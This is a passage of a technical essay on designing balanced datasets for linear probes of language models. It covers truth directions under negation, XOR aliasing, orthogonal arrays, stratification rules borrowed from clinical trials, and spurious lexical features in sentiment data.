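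Shah expected XORs to be weak because a model represents its basic features more strongly than combinations of them. But if the model computes the association first and truth second, the association, which misleads the probe, is the basic feature, and truth is the weaker combination at that stage. A dataset builder therefore can't assume that the intended label is the more salient of two aliased features.

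### How the balance changes with depth

If truth forms after the association, the polarity-sensitive direction should dominate in early layers and the general one later. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, measured this in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers. At every layer, they trained a logistic-regression probe on affirmative statements about city locations and tested it on the negated versions. From layer 4 on, the probes were nearly perfect on held-out affirmative statements. On negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC close to 0, so they scored the false statement above the true one in almost every pair. In the middle layers, the probes also worked on negated statements.

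They also estimated how much of the truth-related variance in the activations lay along each of the two directions.

| Layer | Polarity-sensitive direction | General direction | Surviving signal by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | about 0.38 | about 0.1 | −0.58 |
| 12 | about 0.33 | about 0.33 | 0 |
| 16 | declining | larger of the two | positive |

The last column uses these shares of variance as the squared lengths of **r** and **v**. At layer 7 the formula gives (0.1 − 0.38) / (0.1 + 0.38), or about −0.58. With normally distributed noise, a probe with an AUROC of 0.999 on affirmative statements would have an AUROC of about 0.04 on negated statements, which agrees with the inversion that Poulis and colleagues observed. The predicted crossover at layer 12 also fits, since it falls between the last inverted layer and the middle layers where transfer works. The comparison is rough because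 at layer 7 the two directions together account for less than half of the truth-related variance, and the formula ignores the rest.

The early probes detect a combination of polarity and truth, such as the match between city and country. Poulis and colleagues describe these probes as capturing mainly sentence polarity, which is misleading. A probe that detected polarity would give every affirmative statement about the same score and would be useless on the training data.

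Bürger and colleagues analysed layer 12. Poulis and colleagues therefore argue that the two-dimensional picture describes a transitional stage of the model's computation, not a universal property of truth directions. The two accounts are compatible because the formula has the same two directions at every layer and only their lengths change.

The same progression appears in Marks and Tegmark's older plots for LLaMA-2-13B. In early layers, statements about cities and their negations separated into true and false along opposite directions. By layer 12 the two axes were roughly at right angles, and in later layers they pointed the same way. Since the surviving signal is the cosine of the angle between these axes, it would be near −1, then near 0, then near 1. Marks's transfer test used the same model at layer 14, shortly after the axes were at right angles, so the disappointing transfer to negated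 statements is about what the formula predicts.

Larger models seem more likely to represent truth along a common direction. Marks and Tegmark found that in LLaMA-2-13B, true and false statements of the form "*x* is larger than *y*" separated in the opposite direction from those of the form "*x* is smaller than *y*", while in the 70-billion-parameter version both separated along a common direction. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* that not all models have a consistent truth direction, and that more capable models have stronger ones, particularly under negation.

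Probes can fail even at late layers of a large model, though. Levinstein and Herrmann's probes failed on LLaMA 30B at its last layer and at two others within eight layers of the end. Their study differed from that of Poulis and colleagues in the kind of probe, the variety of the statements and the age of the model, among other things, so it's hard to say which difference mattered. Poulis and colleagues tested only models with between 2 and 9 billion parameters. A builder who relies on a late layer instead of collecting negated statements therefore takes a risk that depends on the model.

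### Separable is not the same as transferable

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) report a result in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* that seems to contradict all this. They altered true and false statements in ways ranging from typing errors to translation, and measured how well probes could still tell true from false. Negation did not change the AUROC of a non-linear probe on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They concluded that the model's representation of truth is robust to negation and that the earlier failures were due to the trained probes.

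But Haller and colleagues trained a new probe on each altered dataset and tested it on statements altered in the same way. Their result shows that true and false negated statements are separable, but not whether a probe trained on affirmative statements would work on them. The formula predicts both findings. Negated statements separate along **v** − **r**, which has the same length as **v** + **r** when **v** and **r** are at right angles, so a new probe should do equally well on affirmative and negated statements. The formula also supports their conclusion about the cause of the failure, because the information is present and the affirmative training set points the probe in the wrong direction.

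The other alterations weakened the separation between true and false statements in the model's representations. Translating the statements into French or Spanish lowered the probes' AUROC even though the probes were trained and tested on translated text, and typing errors also lowered it. Adding translated examples to the training data can therefore recover only the separation that remains.

Training on both affirmative and negated statements appears to work where the model has a general truth direction. *Social Priors* (2026) uses the estimator of Bürger and colleagues on Qwen3-32B, with four sets of 354 statements: city locations, Spanish translations, and the negations of each. The resulting direction had an AUROC of 1.0 on both affirmative and negated statements. On 200 held-out statements, run through 15 fine-tuned versions of the model, the median AUROC was 0.96, but at a threshold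 that let through 1 per cent of the false statements, the median version caught only half of the true ones. The probe read layer 49, where the polarity-sensitive direction may already have faded. An affirmative-only probe at the same layer would show how much of the success is due to including negated statements, but *Social Priors* does not include that comparison.

### Does the model use the combination?

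These studies all show what a probe can read, but in *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026) tested whether models use an XOR that involves negation. They gave Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 Mini an assumption and a claim, such as "John did not visit PlaceA" and "John visited PlaceA", and asked whether the claim must be true, must be false or remains undetermined. If both sentences describe the same event, the answer depends on whether their polarities agree. Doan and colleagues call this agreement relative polarity. It is an XOR of the two polarities, so neither polarity determines it alone.

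The experimenters first use a search procedure to find a 64-dimensional subspace that seems to carry relative polarity. They then run the model on a base prompt, replace the component of the activation in that subspace with the component from a second prompt with a different relative polarity, and check whether the answer changes as predicted. The prediction held in at least 99 per cent of cases in both models, even on the least successful type of control. Scrambling the subspace reduced accuracy by 50 to 64 percentage points more than scrambling a random subspace of the same size. The two separate polarities were harder to manipulate. Swaps worked in 68 to 88 per cent of cases at the end of the claim, and in many fewer at the point where the model gives its answer.

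Doan and colleagues found the subspace using only "did not", but it also worked almost as well for "never" and for "failed to", which contains no negating word. So, at least in these two models, an XOR of polarities is part of the computation rather than a stray pattern that a probe picks up. But this XOR is close to the answer the model has to give, so the result doesn't suggest that models use arbitrary XORs, such as that of a speaker's name with the presence of "not".

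The study by Doan and colleagues also has an aliasing problem. The search for the subspace left out one condition, in which the second prompt had the same relative polarity as the base prompt but its two sentences described different events. A swap with such a prompt should leave the answer unchanged, but it did so in only 0.1 to 13.5 per cent of cases. Swaps with prompts of the opposite relative polarity reversed the answer almost every time, as they should, so a test limited to those would have missed the failure. Doan and colleagues note that a better subspace may exist, but the one they found tracks relative polarity only when the two sentences describe the same event.

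### Covariates that nobody thought to vary

Negation is an easy case because researchers know to look for it. Other covariates are constant in a dataset because everyone wrote the examples the same way. Poulis and colleagues found one in the prompt. They trained probes on bare statements, then tested them on the same kinds of statements placed between the question "Is the following correct?" and the word "Answer". For simple statements about cities and their negations, performance fell sharply at some layers. The probe directions from the two formats were nearly orthogonal for these statements, although probes from differently worded instructions agreed closely with each other. Changing the final colon to a full stop made almost no difference, which rules out the last character as the cause.

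*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* describes a similar failure across kinds of lying in Llama-3.3-70B. Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own kind of data. But a probe trained on cases where the usual expectation of a truthful answer is inverted had an AUROC of only about 0.28 on ordinary truth, which covered five types of statement, including empirical, logical and fictional ones. Training on all the kinds together restored high performance on each. So a direction that works for all of them exists, but a probe trained on only one kind doesn't necessarily find it.

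A reader of *Truth is Universal* asked whether the general direction **t**_G might also be a combination that depends on some further feature, and so fail on French text, for example. The reply was that nobody can rule this out, because nobody can test every change in the data. But the direction works on new topics, new types of statement, realistic lies, and sentences that end in an exclamation mark, although the training statements all ended in a full stop. Each of these tests removes one possible alias, and the ones that remain involve features that no one has yet varied.

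## What full cross-stratification costs and what cheaper designs leave open

Each covariate that a builder varies multiplies the number of cells. A truth dataset with 20 topics, 2 polarities, 5 length bands and 3 formats (for example, a bare statement, a reply to a question and a claim by a named speaker) has 20 × 2 × 5 × 3 = 600 cells. Dividing each cell into true and false statements gives 1,200 combinations, so ten examples of each require 12,000 statements. Adding a covariate with four values, such as the language of the text, raises the totals to 2,400 cells and 48,000 statements.

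### Conditions by order

Balancing one covariate at a time is much easier because it imposes far fewer conditions. If the whole dataset and 19 of the 20 topics are evenly split, the last topic must be too, so topic contributes 19 independent conditions. Polarity contributes 1, length 4 and format 2. Balancing a pair of covariates jointly adds the product of their separate numbers, so topic and length add 19 × 4 = 76. The same rule applies to larger groups.

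| Label balanced on | Conditions, four covariates | Conditions with a fifth, four-valued covariate |
|---|---|---|
| the whole dataset and each covariate | 27 | 30 |
| also each pair | 174 | 255 |
| also each group of three | 448 | 970 |
| every cell | 600 | 2,400 |

Marginal balance meets 27 of the 600 conditions. Also balancing every pair of covariates raises this to 174, and the largest table to fill is then topic by length, with 100 cells. The fifth covariate adds only three conditions to marginal balance but quadruples the number for full cross-stratification.

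### Two statements per occupied cell

Joint balance needs only one true and one false statement per occupied cell, and cells may be empty, so it doesn't require 12,000 statements. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) uses pairs such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet", which share a subject and a template and differ in one content word. Both statements in a pair fall in the same cell, so the dataset is jointly balanced on every covariate that the word change doesn't affect, including unrecorded ones. The word that changes still needs the precaution that Marks and Tegmark took with "China".

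The other 10,800 statements mostly pay for coverage, and random choice can supply much of that. Suppose the covariates have two values each and the builder draws a random cell for each true-false pair. The difference-of-means probe is then

**μ**⁺ − **μ**⁻ = 2(**v** + Σ_S *c*_S **r**_S),

where **r**_S is the direction for the XOR of truth with the covariates in the set *S*, and *c*_S is the average over the pairs of the product of those covariates. A full grid makes every *c*_S zero. With *P* random pairs, each has a standard deviation of 1/√*P*, which is 0.04 for 600 pairs. Those pairs would occupy only about 380 of 600 equally likely cells, yet no single XOR would contribute much.

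The probe itself may need even fewer examples. Checkervarty trained probes on between 10 and 590 synthetic conversations. On Gemma-3-27B-IT, probes for high-stakes situations and harmful replies came within a few hundredths of their final AUROC at 80 examples. Probes for whether a reply follows the user's instruction needed several hundred to get that close. For all three labels, a probe needed about the same number of examples of a given kind of conversation to learn that kind. The labels differed in whether examples of one kind also helped with the others.

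By Checkervarty's rough formula, a mixed dataset needs about 1 + 2(*K* − 1)(1 − *T*) times as many examples as a dataset of the target kind alone, where *K* is the number of kinds of conversation and *T* is the AUROC of a probe trained on one kind and tested on the others. For high-stakes situations, with four kinds and *T* = 0.98, the multiplier is 1.1. For instructions, with six kinds and *T* = 0.80, it is 3, though the measured value was about 5. The formula describes learning speed and doesn't address confounds, but the transfer test behind it shows which covariates are worth covering. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes on single tones, languages, lengths or styles and found no significant loss of accuracy on the others, so a builder could leave many of those cells empty for that label.

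Their dataset shows how quickly the cells of a real dataset run short of examples. Its 8,000 texts, written by GPT-4o, cover 4 tones, 4 languages, 5 styles and 4 lengths, which makes 320 cells. If these covariates were independent, the cell for casual, very short, third-person English texts would hold about 123 examples, and the one for long, angry French prompts about 5. Adding the texts' 44 topics raises the number of cells to 14,080, more than the number of texts.

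McKenzie and colleagues avoided the worst of this by generating messages in pairs. GPT-4o wrote a high-stakes and a low-stakes situation with the same topic, user role and kind of impact, then a message for each in the same tone, language, style and length. This balances all seven covariates jointly before filtering. Filtering may have removed only one message from some pairs. The paper's counts cover one covariate at a time, so they don't show how often that happened.

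### Cells that resist filling

Some combinations of properties cannot exist. *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax* (Amini, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) varies the grammatical gender of Spanish nouns while keeping the noun the same. Inanimate nouns have only one gender (*puente*, "bridge", is masculine), so the cells for their other gender are empty. The study therefore uses only animate nouns, such as *programador* and *programadora*.

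Other combinations are grammatical but odd. For example, switching the gender in a sentence about a woman who gave birth to six babies produces a sentence about a man giving birth. Many negated statements in truth datasets are also odd, since people would not ordinarily say that Osaka is not in Chile. If a model processes odd sentences differently, filling such a cell introduces oddity as a new covariate tied to the combination.

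Negation also lengthens most sentences. "Not" adds one word, and changing "means" to "does not mean" adds two. *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (2026) uses 12,000 sentence pairs that differ only in the negation cue, but any length the cue adds remains. In a dataset with length bands, the extra words push some negated statements into the next band and leave fewer in the short, negated cells. A builder can pad the affirmative statements ("is in fact in France"), but the padding phrase then predicts the polarity. A negative prefix, as in "incorrect", adds no word, but many predicates have no such form. *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (2026) treats these affixes as a separate type of negation.

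Length can also predict the label inside a band that has equal numbers of true and false statements. For example, the band from 10 to 19 words could hold 50 true statements of 10 to 14 words and 50 false ones of 15 to 19, so length would identify every label. Narrower bands reduce the problem, but using ten bands instead of five would double the number of cells from 600 to 1,200.

*Verifiable but Not Predictable* (2026) shows how much controlling exactly for length can change results. It tests whether probes on sentence embeddings can estimate the number of propositions in a sentence. Token count alone correlated with the reference count at 0.81, higher than the correlations for two of the three probes. On pairs of exactly equal length, where chance is 0.5, the probes scored between 0.67 and 0.71. CPIDR, an established rule-based counter, scored 0.42, so its apparent accuracy had come from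 length.

Language models can write examples for any cell, but they tend to favour certain words in each. McKenzie and colleagues found that GPT-4o, when prompted directly, relied on particular words to convey high or low stakes. They varied the prompts and removed texts with the most revealing words, but report that a classifier based only on which words occur still reaches 88.9 per cent accuracy on the training data. Some of its cues are legitimate, since an "emergency" usually is high-stakes. But "whiskers" was among the best predictors of low stakes, even though the generation procedure paired high- and low-stakes texts on every topic, including pets. Vocabulary was not one of the seven balanced covariates. On real conversations, the probes far outperformed a classifier based on word statistics, so they had learned more than the vocabulary.

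Synthetic examples can also fill a cell without resembling the real texts that belong there. In Checkervarty's experiments, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.99 or 1.00 on one kind of conversation when given real examples of that kind, but only 0.84 to 0.96 when given generated ones. Adding more generated examples did not close the gap.

### Writing every version or sampling natural text

A builder who controls the wording can fill all 600 cells by writing every version of each fact. Each fact has 60 versions, covering 2 polarities, 5 lengths and 3 formats, with a true and a false form of each combination. Two hundred facts, ten per topic, then yield the 12,000 statements, and every cell is exactly balanced. But the dataset contains only 200 distinct facts, and all 60 versions of a fact have to go in the same split, either training or test.

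The grid is complete only for facts whose versions are all acceptable. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) added negation to sentences from a translation benchmark and kept only the items that a language model verified in all four of the study's languages, which left 216. The requirement is much stricter with 60 versions: if a checker accepted each one independently with 99 per cent probability, only about 55 per cent of the facts (0.99⁶⁰) would remain.

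Natural text has more variety but fills cells unevenly. Amini and colleagues' training and development data from AnCora, a collection of parsed Spanish sentences, contains 1,029 masculine and 203 feminine animate nouns. Discarding masculine nouns until the counts match would keep a third of these nouns. By contrast, *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* lost only 12 per cent of its examples (from 1,523 to 1,340) when it equalised the counts of five forms of negation, because the counts were already nearly equal.

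When there are many cells, balancing labels by discarding statements loses a lot of data, even if the text is spread evenly. Suppose statements fall at random into the 1,200 combinations of cell and label, all equally likely, and the builder drops the surplus statements of the more common label in each cell. The table shows the expected result.

| Statements collected | Average per combination | Share kept | Cells with both labels |
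|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | 1 | 48% | 240 of 600 |
| 6,000 | 5 | 75% | nearly all |
| 12,000 | 10 | 82% | all |

Amini and colleagues used a method between the two. They took natural sentences and used an algorithm to generate a counterpart for each by changing a noun's gender or number and adjusting the articles and adjectives that depend on it. A native speaker judged 73 of 100 sampled counterparts correct. Probes that predicted gender from a representation of the whole sentence scored above 90 per cent on the original data and about 60 per cent once the counterparts were included, so most of their success had come from other properties that go along with gender. Errors in the counterparts probably lowered the score somewhat, but an error rate of about a quarter is unlikely to explain a fall of 30 points.

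They also compared natural sentences with 2,740 pairs built from templates. The average effect of gender on the model's representations pointed in nearly the same direction in two collections of natural text, but in a quite different direction in the templates. For a label that a single edit can change, natural sentences with one counterpart each seem a better use of effort than many versions of a few templates. The pairs are jointly balanced on whatever the edit leaves unchanged, and only one rewrite per sentence has to succeed.

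### Sixteen combinations instead of 256

When each combination takes a lot of work to set up, a builder can choose a subset that balances the label against combinations of covariates up to a certain size. An orthogonal array of strength *t* is a table in which, for any *t* columns, every combination of values appears in the same number of rows. If one column is the label and the others are covariates, an array of strength 3 balances the label against every pair of covariates, because the label and any two covariates make three columns.

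Seven two-valued covariates and the label have 2⁸ = 256 combinations. An array of strength 3 needs only 16 of them. In its first eight rows, the label is "true", the covariates *a*, *b* and *c* take all eight combinations of + and −, and the other four covariates are the products *d* = *ab*, *e* = *ac*, *f* = *bc* and *g* = *abc*.

| *a* | *b* | *c* | *d* | *e* | *f* | *g* | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
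| + | + | + | + | + | + | + | true |
| + | + | − | + | − | − | − | true |
| + | − | + | − | + | − | − | true |
| + | − | − | − | − | + | + | true |
| − | + | + | − | − | + | − | true |
| − | + | − | − | + | − | + | true |
| − | − | + | + | − | − | + | true |
| − | − | − | + | + | + | − | true |

The eight false rows are the same rows with every sign reversed. For any two covariates, such as *d* and *e*, each of the four sign combinations occurs twice among the true rows. Reversing the signs turns (+, +) into (−, −) and (+, −) into (−, +), so each combination also occurs twice among the false rows. A classifier given only two covariates therefore performs at chance.

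With three covariates the confound can be perfect. Every true row has *d* = *ab*, so the product *abd* is + there. The false rows reverse all three signs, so the product is − in each of them. If *a*, *b* and *d* stand for topic, polarity and length, the label is their three-way XOR. Seven of the 35 possible triples determine the label in this way (*abd*, *ace*, *afg*, *bcf*, *beg*, *cdg* and *def*), as does the product of all seven covariates. Of the 127 balance conditions that apply once the classes are equal in size, the array meets 119 and violates the other eight as badly as possible.

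This is a good trade only if the directions for three-way XORs are short. Suppose each of the seven is *ρ* times as long as **v**, all are at right angles, and higher-order terms are negligible. The difference of means then contains **v** and all seven directions in full. If a statement has the covariates of one of the 16 rows but the opposite label, all seven XORs subtract from the truth signal, leaving 1 − 7*ρ*² of it. This is 0.93 at *ρ* = 0.1, but above *ρ* ≈ 0.38 it is negative and the probe ranks such statements backwards.

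Industrial experimenters make the same tradeoff. *Fractional Factorial Designs* (Rocke, 2025) describes a product stability test that covers four factors in eight runs by setting one factor, monomer concentration, to the product of the other three. This works well if three-way interactions are small, as they often are in industrial processes.

A builder who can write both a true and a false statement for the same cell can do better with the same 16 combinations by keeping the eight rows in the table and writing both statements for each. Every occupied cell then has both labels, so no function of the covariates predicts the label. Some aliasing remains, but it is of a higher order. Since *abd* is + in every row, truth coincides with the XOR of truth, *a*, *b* and *d*, which combines four features instead of three. The drawback is that the covariates now determine one another (*d* is always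 *ab*), so if the probe later fails, the builder can't tell from the data which covariate is responsible.

Either array reduces the number of distinct combinations needed, but not the number of statements. Repeating the 16-row design 100 times gives 1,600 statements, and the label still exactly equals each of the seven products. By contrast, drawing 1,600 combinations at random from the full 256 leaves each of the 127 averages with a standard deviation of only 0.025. An array is therefore worth using when each combination needs a hand-written template or a carefully checked prompt, but not when a program can generate any combination without extra work.

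Arrays also work poorly with covariates that have many values, because the number of rows must be a multiple of the number of combinations for every pair of columns. Sloane's *A library of over 200 orthogonal arrays* marks a published 96-row array as nonexistent because 3 × 6 = 18 does not divide 96. In the 600-cell dataset, topic makes 100 combinations with length, 60 with format and 40 with polarity. The smallest number divisible by all three is 600, so an array would need as many rows as there are cells. A design with 16 topics, 4 length bands, 2 formats and 2 polarities has 256 cells, but Sloane lists a 64-row array that fits it once some of the array's four-valued columns are reduced to two values. One true and one false statement per row would make 128 statements.

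### The same problem in clinical trials

Researchers running clinical trials have faced this choice for decades. They divide patients between treatments and try to balance the groups on factors that affect recovery, such as age and tumour stage. In probing data, the label corresponds to the treatment, statements to patients, and covariates to these factors. In stratified randomisation, researchers group patients into strata, one for each combination of factors, and assign the patients in each stratum in small blocks, for example one of every two to each treatment.

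Stratified randomization loses its benefit when there are too many strata. Therneau (1993), in *How many Stratification Factors is "Too Many" to Use in a Randomization Plan?*, simulated trials of 100 patients with blocks of two. A stratum with an even number of patients is balanced, and one with an odd number is off by one. With thousands of strata, nearly every patient is alone in a stratum, so the method is like tossing a coin for each patient. It loses about half of its benefit when the number of strata reaches half the number of patients.

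The usual alternative is minimisation, which Pocock and Simon described in *Sequential treatment assignment with balancing for prognostic factors* (1975). For each characteristic of a new patient, the version Therneau tested counts how many earlier patients with that characteristic received each treatment. It then adds up the counts for each treatment and assigns the new patient to the one with the smaller total. This balances each factor separately. The table gives the root mean square difference in patient numbers between the two treatment groups in Therneau's simulations.

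| Two-valued factors in the scheme | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap within one value of a factor, stratified | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.9 | 5.9 | 6.7 | 7.0 |
| Gap within one value of a factor, minimisation | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Gap within one combination of two factors, stratified | 0.7 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 4.8 | 4.9 |
| Gap within one combination of two factors, minimisation | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |

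With two factors, minimisation balances each factor about as well as stratification does but leaves a gap more than three times as large in their combination. With eight or more factors, minimisation balances both the factors and their combinations better, because stratification no longer balances either well. To balance the combinations, Therneau proposes treating each pair of factors as a single factor with four values. In his simulations, this kept the gap within a combination at 2.1 or less, and the separate factors stayed balanced. He suggests doing this only for the few pairs that matter.

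He also points out that stratified assignment is equivalent to fitting a linear discriminant model that predicts the treatment from the factors and all their interactions, then giving each new patient the treatment predicted to be less likely. A model without interactions balances as well as minimisation does. A probe builder can similarly fit a classifier that predicts the label from the covariates and the pairs of covariates that matter, then give each new statement the less likely label.

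Trial statisticians have proposed many conflicting rules for the number of strata. McPherson, Campbell and Elbourne (2012), in *Use of randomisation in clinical trials*, surveyed British researchers, who suggested limits from 1 to 100. Silcocks (2012), in *How many strata in an RCT*, reviews several rules and adds one. He assumes that patients fall into strata at random and allows at most a 1 per cent chance that a given stratum has fewer than ten patients. This requires an average of (√10 + 2.33/2)² ≈ 18.7 patients per stratum, so a trial of 250 patients can have 13 strata. The table applies the rules to the 600 cells.

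| Rule | Statements for 600 cells |
|---|---|
| Fewer strata than patients divided by block size (blocks of two) | more than 1,200 |
| Strata below a quarter of the units assigned | more than 2,400 |
| At least 10 patients per stratum on average, preferably 20 | 6,000 to 12,000 |
| At most a 1% chance of fewer than 10 in a stratum | about 11,200 |
| An average of 50 to 100 patients per stratum | 30,000 to 60,000 |

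The quarter rule comes from *Allocation techniques for balance at baseline in cluster randomized trials*, a review of trials that assign whole groups, such as clinics. Silcocks's rule counts both treatments together. Getting at least ten true and ten false statements in each cell, with the same 1 per cent risk of falling short for each, would take about 22,500 statements, because an average of ten leaves many combinations with fewer.

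Too many strata can make a trial miss a real treatment effect. Medical Xpress (2022) reports a study by SWOG, an American cancer-trials network, which found that small trials would detect such an effect about 88 per cent of the time without stratification, 75 per cent with four factors and 55 per cent with six. Silcocks gives a general reason: a stratum whose patients all received the same treatment contributes nothing to a stratified analysis. Similarly, a cell of probing data whose statements are all true is no use for balancing.

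*Design and analysis of randomized clinical trials requiring prolonged observation* (1976) argues that large trials hardly ever need stratification, provided that the analysis takes the patients' prognosis into account. Random assignment keeps large groups similar on every factor and combination, measured or not. The same is true of a large probing dataset if its builder can choose each statement's label at random, but not if the builder collects existing text, where the label comes with the statement. If true statements in the source tend to be affirmative about geography and negated about biology, a larger sample reproduces that pattern more precisely.

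## When balancing combinations removes the thing being measured

Some sets of variables determine the label by definition, so balancing the label on all their combinations would remove the property that the probe should detect. This is a reason not to cross every variable with every other, in addition to the extra data that full crossing requires.

### From single words to pairs

Gardner and colleagues want single words to be uninformative about the label because context can change what any word contributes to the meaning, and a competent reader doesn't judge a text by one word. They therefore count every correlation between a single word and the label as spurious, though they concede that the word "amazing" is useful to someone who only wants to sort film reviews accurately.

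Schwartz and Stanovsky reply that the same reasoning applies to pairs of words. "Very good" usually expresses approval, but not in "not very good". They illustrate this with a sentiment dataset that has four training phrases.

| Phrase | Sentiment |
|---|---|
| very good | positive |
| very bad | negative |
| not good | negative |
| not bad | positive |

Each word occurs once in a positive phrase and once in a negative one, so the dataset is balanced on words, but each pair occurs with only one label. A model can fit these phrases perfectly by learning what the words mean or by memorising the pairs. A model that memorised the pairs would get "not very good" wrong, because that phrase contains "very good", and could only guess at "good" on its own.

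The same thing can happen with real data. In *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023) reweighted three large collections of sentence pairs to make thousands of single words less predictive of the label. The table gives the average gap between a label's share among the examples containing a word, or a pair of adjacent words, and its share in the whole dataset.

| Dataset | Words, before | Words, after | Pairs, before | Pairs, after |
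|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 0.057 | 0.040 | 0.059 | 0.122 |
| QNLI | 0.042 | 0.012 | 0.134 | 0.173 |
| QQP | 0.154 | 0.047 | 0.215 | 0.224 |

Reweighting made the words more balanced but the pairs less balanced. Models trained on the reweighted SNLI and QQP data still did significantly better on examples whose labels matched the usual associations of their words. Serrano and colleagues suggest that the models may have picked up the bias through the pairs. Some of the added imbalance in the pairs may be noise, since reweighting concentrates the weight on fewer examples. The experiment tests only reweighting, and someone who builds a dataset by writing new examples has more freedom.

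### Balancing the pairs as well

The obvious next step is to balance the pairs too. Schwartz and Stanovsky show where this leads with a dataset for learning XOR.

| Original input | Label | Added input | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 0 | 0 | ∗ 0 0 | 1 |
| 0 1 | 1 | ∗ 0 1 | 0 |
| 1 0 | 1 | ∗ 1 0 | 0 |
| 1 1 | 0 | ∗ 1 1 | 1 |

The original rows are balanced on each digit, and the pair of digits determines the label, which is what a model should learn. With the added rows, every pair occurs with both labels, so the XOR of the digits no longer predicts the label. A model could still learn to flip the answer whenever the asterisk is present, but balancing triples would remove that signal too. In general, if the longest document has *n* words, balancing every combination of up to *n* features leaves no signal.

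The sentiment table and the original XOR table have the same structure, with two binary features whose combination determines the label. Counts therefore can't show whether a combination is a confound, because that depends on what the label means.

### Truth as an XOR

As the statements about Porto showed, a sentence's truth is the XOR, up to a sign, of whether the underlying claim is true and whether the sentence negates it. Crossing these two features gives four cells.

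| Underlying claim | Polarity | Statements a builder can write |
|---|---|---|
| true | affirmative | only true ones |
| true | negated | only false ones |
| false | affirmative | only false ones |
| false | negated | only true ones |

Joint balance requires both labels in every occupied cell, but here each cell can hold only one. New statements could fix the 100/0 dataset, but they can't help here because an affirmative statement of a true claim is always true. The only way to balance these cells is to mislabel half of the statements in each, which makes the labels meaningless.

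Balancing truth on each feature separately is possible and useful. If truth is coded as *y*, the claim as *a* and polarity as *b*, each +1 or −1, then *y* = *ab*. The average of *ya* is then the average of *b*, and the average of *yb* is the average of *a*. Truth is therefore balanced on both features when half of the statements are negated and half of the claims are true. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* uses such a design, writing each fact in four forms: affirmative and true, affirmative and false, negated and true, negated and false. Neither feature alone predicts truth, but their combination does. This balance matters most in early layers, where Poulis and colleagues found that the direction that reverses under negation dominates.

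### Which variables to cross

A workable rule is to cross the variables that the label should not depend on, but never a set that determines the label by definition. The first half draws on counterfactual invariance, which Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, define as the requirement that changing an irrelevant part of the input should not change a model's prediction. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, applies the idea to datasets. In "the pizza was amazing", replacing "pizza" with "movie" usually leaves the sentiment unchanged, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. He argues that dataset builders should concentrate on removing correlations between the label and features like "pizza", and that identifying such features requires knowledge of the task.

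Polarity complicates the rule because a statement's truth depends on it, but the XOR of polarity and topic is the confound in the 70/30 dataset, so a builder has good reason to cross them. Crossing them is safe because topic and polarity together don't determine whether a statement is true. A builder can test a design by trying to write a true and a false example for every cell.

| Variables crossed | Can every cell hold both labels? | What to do |
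|---|---|---|
| topic, length, format | yes | cross them |
| topic, polarity, length | yes | cross them |
| city, country | yes, if some statements are negated | cross them |
| city, country, polarity | no | leave at least one out of the cross |
| underlying claim, polarity | no | balance on each separately |

The same test applies to the task Doan and colleagues studied, where a model judges whether a claim follows from an assumption. Two factors together determine the answer: whether the claim and the assumption describe the same event, and whether their polarities agree. A builder therefore shouldn't cross both factors.

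Passing the test doesn't guarantee that balancing will work. In *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024) trained networks to tell whether a handwritten digit was smaller or larger than 5, after adding red or blue noise that correlated with the answer. Balancing the label against the colour raised accuracy on uncorrelated images from 0.717 to 0.880. They call this joint balancing, although it involves only one covariate. Then they made the colour depend on the label, so that the noise was one colour if either the label or a second binary factor was 1, and the other colour if both were 0. When they balanced the label against the second factor, accuracy on the worst group of images was 0.000.

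If label and factor are balanced and independent, the four combinations are equally common. The colour for "either" appears in three of them, two of which have label 1, and the other colour appears only with label 0. Colour alone therefore predicts the label with 75 per cent accuracy. The same could happen in text if a writer used "immediately" whenever a message was either high-stakes or angry. Balancing stakes against tone would leave the word predictive, so the builder would need to balance on the word as well. Schrouff and colleagues recommend working out which variables cause which before balancing anything.

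### Sentiment and negation words

Sentiment is harder because its label depends on words that a builder would also like to control. Eisenstein analyses sentences made of a subject, a verb that may be negated, and an adjective, such as "The pizza isn't disappointing". Sentiment should not depend on the subject, so the builder can cross the subject with either negation or the adjective. But negation and the adjective together determine the sentiment, so crossing them with each other would leave nothing to detect.

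Balancing on the adjective and the negation separately is possible but demanding. Suppose that one in ten positive sentences and one in ten negative sentences are negated. Negation then doesn't predict sentiment, but a probe that uses only the adjective is 90 per cent accurate. Making the adjective uninformative as well requires half of the sentences to be negated. Real reviews contain far fewer negated sentences than that, but a builder who writes sentences from templates can reach that proportion. This is worth doing if the probe should detect what the writer thinks rather than the presence of favourable words. Eisenstein points out that neither balance nor invariance gives a reason to treat the adjective differently from the negation, so the builder has to justify that choice some other way.

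Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, name the two kinds of feature. A director's name in a film review is irrelevant, because changing it does not change the sentiment. A word such as "not" is necessary, because determining the label requires knowing whether the word is there, but not sufficient, because the label also depends on the rest of the sentence.

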